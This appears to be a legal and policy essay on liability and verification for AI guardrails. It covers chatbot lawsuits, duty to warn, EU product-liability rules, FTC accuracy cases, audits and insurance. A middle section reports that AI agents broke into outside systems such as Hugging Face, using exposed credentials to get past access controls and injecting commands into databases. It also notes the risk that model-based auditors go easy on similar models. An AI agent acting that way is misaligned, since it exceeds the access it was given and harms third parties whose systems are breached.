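So far the parties have argued mostly about where the case should be heard. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that it belongs in British Columbia, where the witnesses and many records are. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) summarises the province's reply that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States. The choice of court could decide how much the families receive, since the individual plaintiffs say some of them could recover little more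 than funeral costs under British Columbia's rules.

On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge ordered the release of the chat logs on December 8, with instructions for making weapons and some names removed. The judge called ChatGPT's responses a central issue in the cases. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable, but it lets outsiders check some of the allegations against the logs.

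Other rulings against OpenAI are also narrower than they may appear. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit continue on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had objected to a parallel state-court suit on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge decided only that both suits could proceed.

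### Does a flag create a duty to warn?

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Exceptions depend on a special relationship, and the best-known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and 17 that permit them to.

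Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but courts based the therapist's duty on what the therapist knew and on their relationship with the patient, rather than on a licence. Courts could consider the same factors for an AI company.

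Lior thinks a narrow duty to warn is worth establishing. She notes that AI companies owe their users much weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a warning would be a smaller breach. But she sees serious difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and the staff of an AI company may do worse. A chatbot has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, so there would be many more false alarms. Tarasoff's killer had identified his victim, but when a threat is vague, there may be no particular person to warn.

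These objections are strong against a duty to report every automated flag, but weaker when trained staff have read the conversations and concluded that a real person is in danger. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that this happened. They would still have to prove causation, by showing that a warning in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting the following February.

The plaintiffs can also avoid part of this problem because their suits accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooting as well as failing to report it. A firm has a more ordinary duty not to make a danger worse, so evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter could matter more than OpenAI's failure to call the police.

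OpenAI has denied a duty to warn in another case. It told a Florida court that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's systems had flagged the account.

### Does liability for knowledge discourage monitoring?

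This difference between the two cases gives companies a reason not to look for danger, because what they find can be used as evidence against them. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to avoid monitoring altogether, but she thinks courts would probably not accept wilful blindness when companies know that chatbots sometimes contribute to serious harm.

The guard that costs $200,000 shows what is at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a victim who can point to an ignored flag wins 80% of the time, and a victim of an unmonitored chatbot wins 30% of the time. The harm is still $20 million, with a yearly chance of 3% without the guard and 1% with it. The firm then expects to pay:

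- without the guard: 0.03 × 0.30 × $20 million = $180,000 a year
- with the guard: 0.01 × 0.80 × $20 million = $160,000 a year

The guard would prevent $400,000 of harm, but the firm wouldn't buy it because it would save the firm only $20,000 a year. If courts treated a missing guard as seriously as an ignored flag, the firm would expect to pay 0.03 × 0.80 × $20 million = $480,000 without the guard. The guard would then save the firm $320,000, so buying it would clearly be worthwhile.

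Lior's reply therefore works if courts also enforce the duty to have a reasonable guardrail. Negligence law can do this, because liability can depend on what a firm *should* have known as well as what it knew. A firm could still raise the threshold until the guard flags very little, or delete its logs after a week, and a court might not notice. Lawmakers could also create a safe harbour, which protects firms that monitor properly and act on what they find.

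### When an agent acts on its own

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still raise other defences, such as arguments about causation, foreseeability or another party's share of the fault. The law therefore doesn't make firms automatically liable for whatever their agents do, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

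Older law supports the same conclusion. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and that a contract can bind a company even if its software agreed to the terms without anyone reading them.

Intrusions in 2026 raised harder questions about liability. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to solve difficult tasks. Independent researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages, which OpenAI says it is investigating. Other reports describe attempted intrusions at American government agencies. OpenAI says its agents used exposed credentials to get past access controls and injected commands into databases and servers. It says it has notified dozens of outside organisations.

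In such a case the developer is also the deployer and runs its own guardrails, so it has no supplier or customer to blame. But American hacking laws mostly require that someone acted intentionally or knowingly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 if someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. An engineer who starts a test may not know that the agent will break into another company's computers. AB 316 doesn't solve this problem, because ruling out an excuse doesn't prove the engineer's intent.

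Negligence doesn't require intent, and each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have said even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users did not authorise. Such statements make it hard for those companies to claim surprise, but they may also help a company argue that no reasonable guardrail would have prevented the intrusion. A court could reply that a firm unable to control an agent should not have connected it to the internet. The victims would also have to overcome the limits on recovering purely financial loss, since much of their cost is staff time spent investigating and repairing systems.

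Two lawsuits are testing these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the court agreed, guardrails would become a condition of developing new models rather than an issue to argue after an injury.

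Congress may close the gap over intent. On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, it could make both the firms that build agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something. As of November 9, it was still a bill. Criminal liability would give businesses a strong reason to limit what their agents can access, but it could be harsh on a small business whose agent misbehaves because of a fault in the developer's model.

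### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further than the United States in settling that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that firms place on the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software however the supplier delivers it, including AI systems that run on a remote server. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but the new rules may apply if a firm substantially modifies one later.

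An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use or misuse the product, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A guardrail's failure to catch one message therefore won't always prove a defect, but a chatbot for teenagers with no self-harm guardrail would be hard to defend.

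A guard can count as a component, so if a defective guard makes a chatbot defective, the injured person can claim against both the chatbot's manufacturer and the guard vendor. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person. The vendor has a defence if the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions, such as a badly written policy. The hardware shop might count as the manufacturer if it presents the chatbot under its own name. Volunteers who publish a guard as free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds that guard into its product isn't.

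The new rules also help people who can't see inside the system. Suppose the customer with damaged lungs lives in the EU. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the guard's logs, thresholds and test results. The court must limit this to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It must then presume that the chatbot was defective if any of these is true:

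- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use

If technical complexity makes an injured person's case excessively difficult to prove, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. This gives it a good reason to keep records of how it chose and tested its guardrails, because without those records it would have little evidence for a rebuttal.

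The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. People with those losses, such as the Air Canada passenger, have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

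It's also unclear how the Directive treats bad advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a dangerous answer about drains is only information. The customer would reply that the software is defective because it gives such answers without checking them. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and its content, and European courts will have to decide how to separate the two.

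A directive takes effect through national law, and each member state has until December 9, 2026 to pass its own version. The versions won't be identical, partly because states have some freedom to decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law, so the same injury could lead to compensation in one country but not another.

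## How can claims about a guardrail's reliability be checked and enforced?

A vendor can advertise a guard as "99% accurate" without having tested it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such a claim before anyone gets hurt, because false advertising is illegal in itself. The FTC's closest cases so far concern other AI classifiers, but the same law covers guards.

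### False claims about detectors

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The tool correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI.

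The FTC describes the 53% figure in two ways. In the analysis, it is the share of *AI-written* texts that the tool recognised. This is the tool's recall, which doesn't show how often it mistook human writing for AI writing. In a press release, the FTC calls the figure the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, which would normally reflect both missed AI texts and false alarms. The difference matters to a student whose teacher checks an essay she wrote herself, because only the false-alarm rate affects her.

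The FTC issued its final order against Workado on August 21, 2025, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (2025). Workado may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC yearly compliance reports for four years. The draft that the FTC released for comment would also have required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The draft order would last 20 years, and none of its nine provisions requires Workado to pay anything, but a company that breaks a final order can face a penalty for each violation.

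In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of stadiums, hospitals and schools, including over 800 schools in the United States. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

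The FTC doesn't explain what the 50% is a share of. If half of all harmless pupils set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 of them every morning, but if the 50% is the share of alarms that were false, the school could end up searching very few harmless pupils.

Under the proposed settlement, Evolv could not misrepresent its scanners' accuracy, false-alarm rates or test results, and some schools could cancel their contracts. Evolv told the BBC that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The FTC did not need to, because it only had to show that Evolv's claims went further than its evidence. The FTC has also settled with IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

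In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 for selling an advertising service that supposedly listened to people through their phones. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, the FTC alleged that the firms were just reselling email lists. The FTC also accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers. The service had no safety purpose, but on the same theory, a guardrail vendor that gives a reseller an invented miss rate could be liable for the reseller's advertising too.

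A company may also face legal trouble for hiding what its guardrail does. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a nonbinding policy statement under which it may be deceptive to steer an AI system towards undisclosed goals other than accuracy. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure among such goals, and many companies install guardrails for those reasons. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that companies could still block content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, and set limits to prevent cyberattacks. A guardrail that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide methods doesn't fit neatly into either exception, so a careful company would tell its users about it.

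The FTC has become more reluctant to bring cases that might burden AI companies. *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta) notes that the agency set aside an earlier order against the AI writing company Rytr but still pursues false performance claims. A bigger limitation is that the FTC needs a claim it can test, and a vendor that promises only "enterprise-grade protection" has said too little to be clearly wrong. The standard for reliable evidence about AI performance is also still developing, according to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

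### When EU law regulates the guard itself

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it requires some suppliers to state how accurate their systems are. As adopted in 2024, it defines a *safety component* as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. ChatGPT's self-harm guard seems to fit that definition. But the Act's strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a safety component is high-risk in just two situations:

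- It is for use in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties start on December 2, 2027.
- It belongs to a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The duties start on August 2, 2028.

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready.

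A guard that checks an AI agent's commands to a town's water pumps would therefore probably be high-risk, but a guard on the hardware shop's chatbot would not, even though bad advice about drains can hurt a customer just as badly. The Act's preamble also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a guard that only looks for an attacker's planted instructions might be exempt even at the waterworks.

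The rules can also apply to guards indirectly. The Act treats most AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, so the provider of such a system must show that the whole system complies, including any guard inside it. The provider generally needs a written agreement with the guard's supplier covering the information and technical access needed to show this.

A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its use, and its instructions must state that level and the metric used. It must also withstand faults and attempts to manipulate it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

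The Act sets no maximum miss rate. The waterworks guard's supplier can also assess its own compliance, whereas the maker of a medical device needs an outside body to do this. The published accuracy figure may prove most useful, since buyers can compare it with their own results.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that hold up under deliberate attack. The chapter's examples include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. Signatories could in principle choose other safeguards, and the Code sets no maximum error rate for filters. But signatories must describe their safeguards to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, let independent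 evaluators test their models. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act another way.

### Standards, certificates and audits

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up a process for correcting problems. This makes it more likely that the company measures its guardrail's misses. But a buyer can't learn the number of misses from the certificate, and a company could be certified while running a poor guardrail.

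Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It covers developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year.

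The audits begin on January 1, 2028. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a summary by the state's Republican senators, adds that auditors need proper expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

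This kind of audit can be very useful if the developer has made specific promises. For example, an auditor can ask for test results if the developer's framework commits it to test its weapons guard every month and keep misses below 5%, but has much less to check if the framework only promises "robust safeguards". The law doesn't cover most firms that sell guards, or most businesses that use them, because they are too small.

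California chose a voluntary system in SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney's office confirms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to work out how to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

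Independence may be hard to achieve when testing is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave METR the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. These facts don't make the findings wrong, but an investigator who depends on a company for free computing can't easily insist on a second investigation, and language models tend to be lenient towards models that make similar mistakes. A state that wants independent audits may have to pay for some of the computing.

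### Does a pass protect the developer in court?

In California, a pass does not automatically protect a developer from lawsuits, although early versions of SB 813 would have offered such protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as granting civil immunity for certified AI, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Another early version contained a weaker protection, a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this too, and the official digest of the enacted law mentions no protection from lawsuits.

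By contrast, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft notes that the law creates no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue a developer just for breaking it. That rule doesn't by itself prevent an ordinary negligence claim. A clean audit wouldn't settle such a claim, because American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care, which a jury can weigh against evidence that the guardrail was poor.

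| Check | What the assessor examines | Is it compulsory? | Effect of a pass in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | No | Evidence of care |
| EU assessment of a high-risk system | Whether the system meets the AI Act | Yes, but often by the supplier itself | Evidence, while breaking a safety rule can lead to a presumption of defect |
| Illinois SB 315 audit | Whether a large developer complies with the law | Yes, from 2028 | Evidence of care |
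| California SB 813 assessment | The risks of an AI system or model | No | Evidence of care |

### Trading oversight for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for the protection that California dropped. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would be protected from tort claims when a *customer* misuses its model, for instance to commit fraud. Ball thinks such a system should encourage safeguards such as monitoring for illicit requests, which guards can do.

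He argues that a single government regulator would be too slow to keep up with AI. Competing private bodies could try different methods and abandon those that don't work. They could also inspect a safeguard before it fails, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after somebody has been hurt. A developer would also know in advance what it had to do, instead of finding out from a jury years later.

Critics can reply that this rewards paperwork over results. A developer would need to satisfy the certifier, and once it had done so, it would have less reason to improve. Suppose a certified firm's guard leaves a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million harm, and a better guard would cost an extra $50,000 a year and halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm. With invented odds of winning a lawsuit, the firm's decision looks like this:

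| Protection for certified firms | Victim's chance of winning | Saving from the better guard | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $80,000 | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 40% | $40,000 | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

Competition among certifiers could make this worse. If developers pay the certifiers and can choose among them, a lenient certifier will attract more business than a strict one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

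Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and government oversight of the certifiers could help. The best reply to the paperwork objection is to certify results. A certifier could require the $50,000 improvement itself, test the guard on new cases every few months and withdraw the certificate if misses rose. The state could remove certifiers whose clients' guards kept failing. Coglianese and Crum's examples from food safety and toxic emissions also suggest that checking a firm's own plans can reduce harm.

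That reply is persuasive only for harms that a certifier can measure. A test can estimate how often a guard misses requests for help with phishing emails, but it reveals little about kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet. For those, the threat of a lawsuit may be a developer's main reason to keep looking. A rebuttable presumption that covers only the misuse the certifier tested for seems better than immunity. A victim could still win by showing, for example, that the developer changed the guard's threshold after the test.

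### A guard's verdict as evidence

Parties to a lawsuit can use a guard's logs to show that a company had a warning, as Adam Raine's parents do with OpenAI's flags. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether every flag was correct. The parents mainly have to show that the log is genuine, for example through a certificate from someone who knows how the system produces it.

Accuracy matters far more when the verdict itself is supposed to prove something. Suppose a customer denies having ordered a bank transfer by phone, and the bank's voice-clone detector gave the call a score of 0.03, meaning that the voice was almost certainly real. If the bank wants an expert to tell a federal court that the voice was the customer's because of this score, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The bank must show that, more likely than not:

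- the expert's knowledge will help the court
- the opinion rests on enough facts or data
- the expert's methods are reliable
- the expert applied them reliably to this case

Judges often also ask the questions the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), such as whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it and what its known error rate is. Workado's detector would have had trouble with these questions because its advertised error rate didn't hold for the texts customers gave it. The bank's expert would need error rates for compressed phone calls instead of clean studio recordings. The same questions would apply to an expert who reruns a guard on an old conversation to show that it would have stopped a dangerous answer.

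A party might try to avoid these questions by presenting the score without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's testimony. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The draft has no legal force and could not take effect before December 2027 because it still needs several approvals.

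One objection is that judges can already exclude unreliable machine evidence. Another is that the rule might encourage parties to submit machine output without an expert whom the other side could question. The second objection is serious for guardrails, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a score of 0.03. Still, a judge who had to ask for the detector's error rate would be better able to assess the score than one who accepted it because it came from a computer.

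None of this works without the logs. A US federal judge can sanction a company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit, though the harshest sanctions require an intent to hide the evidence. A company that deletes everything after a week, before any dispute arises, may avoid sanctions. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

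### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers that cover a guardrail's failures have to price that risk, and some prefer to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a general liability policy doesn't cover injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. A shop should therefore check its existing policy before adding a chatbot, because harm from a dangerous answer about drains may no longer be covered.

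Other insurers test an AI system before they cover it. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Armilla assesses the model at the start, and the policy pays only if the model does worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. If the accuracy was 85% at the start and stayed there, the buyer would have no claim.

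The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, that combines an audit of a company's controls with repeated technical tests. Insurers can use the results to set the terms of their coverage.

Such policies could give firms a reason to buy guards even where lawsuits are rare. The guard in the earlier example costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million harm from 3% to 1%. A policy that covered the whole loss would cost the insurer an average of $600,000 a year without the guard and $200,000 with it. If the insurer passed on half of the difference as a discount, the firm would recover the cost of the guard. But if the insurer charged the same premium with or without a guard, insured firms would have less reason to buy one than uninsured firms.

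Insurers can also hold a firm to what it says about its safeguards. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics company's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm could lose its cover in the same way if it told its insurer that a guard checks every answer but switched the guard off at weekends.

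### A claim that somebody could check

The FTC, a court, an insurer and a buyer all need roughly the same information about a guard. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy which no guard can enforce perfectly should come with a tolerated error rate, the kind of use and attacker it assumes, and a person to review mistakes. A vendor could apply this advice to its advertising. For the hardware shop's guard, with an invented name and invented results, a claim might look like this:

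| Item | What the vendor states |
|---|---|
| Guard | ExampleGuard 2.3, with a blocking threshold of 0.80 |
| Policy | Household chemicals policy, version 4. Blocks advice that could lead a customer to cause a toxic gas, a fire or an explosion. Allows safety warnings and ordinary cleaning advice. |
| Traffic | Customers' questions in English and the chatbot's answers, October 2026 |
| Miss rate | 24 of 400 harmful exchanges, or 6.0% (95% confidence interval: 4.1% to 8.8%) |
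| False-alarm rate | 12 of 20,000 harmless exchanges, or 0.06% (95% confidence interval: 0.03% to 0.10%) |
| Attackers | No test of deliberate attempts to get past the guard, and no claim about them |
| Test dates | November 9–20, 2026 |
| Tester | Example Laboratory, for a fixed fee that did not depend on the result |
| Errors | The shop's safety manager reviews reported mistakes within one working day |
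| Expiry | November 20, 2027, or earlier if the guard, threshold or policy changes |

The 20,000 harmless exchanges can come from real traffic, but the laboratory would have to write the harmful ones, ideally with a chemist's help, and keep them from the vendor until after the test. These harmful exchanges are the weakest part of the claim, since synthetic examples tend to be too easy to catch. The vendor should therefore publish how the laboratory wrote them and a few examples that the guard missed.

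The shop could make these figures a warranty in its contract and have another laboratory repeat the test with 100 new harmful exchanges written in the same way. Missing 7 or 8 of them would be consistent with the warranty, but if the guard missed 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A guard with a true miss rate of 8.8% would miss 20 or more in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests. The shop could then demand the refund specified in its contract, and the vendor would have to stop advertising the 6%.
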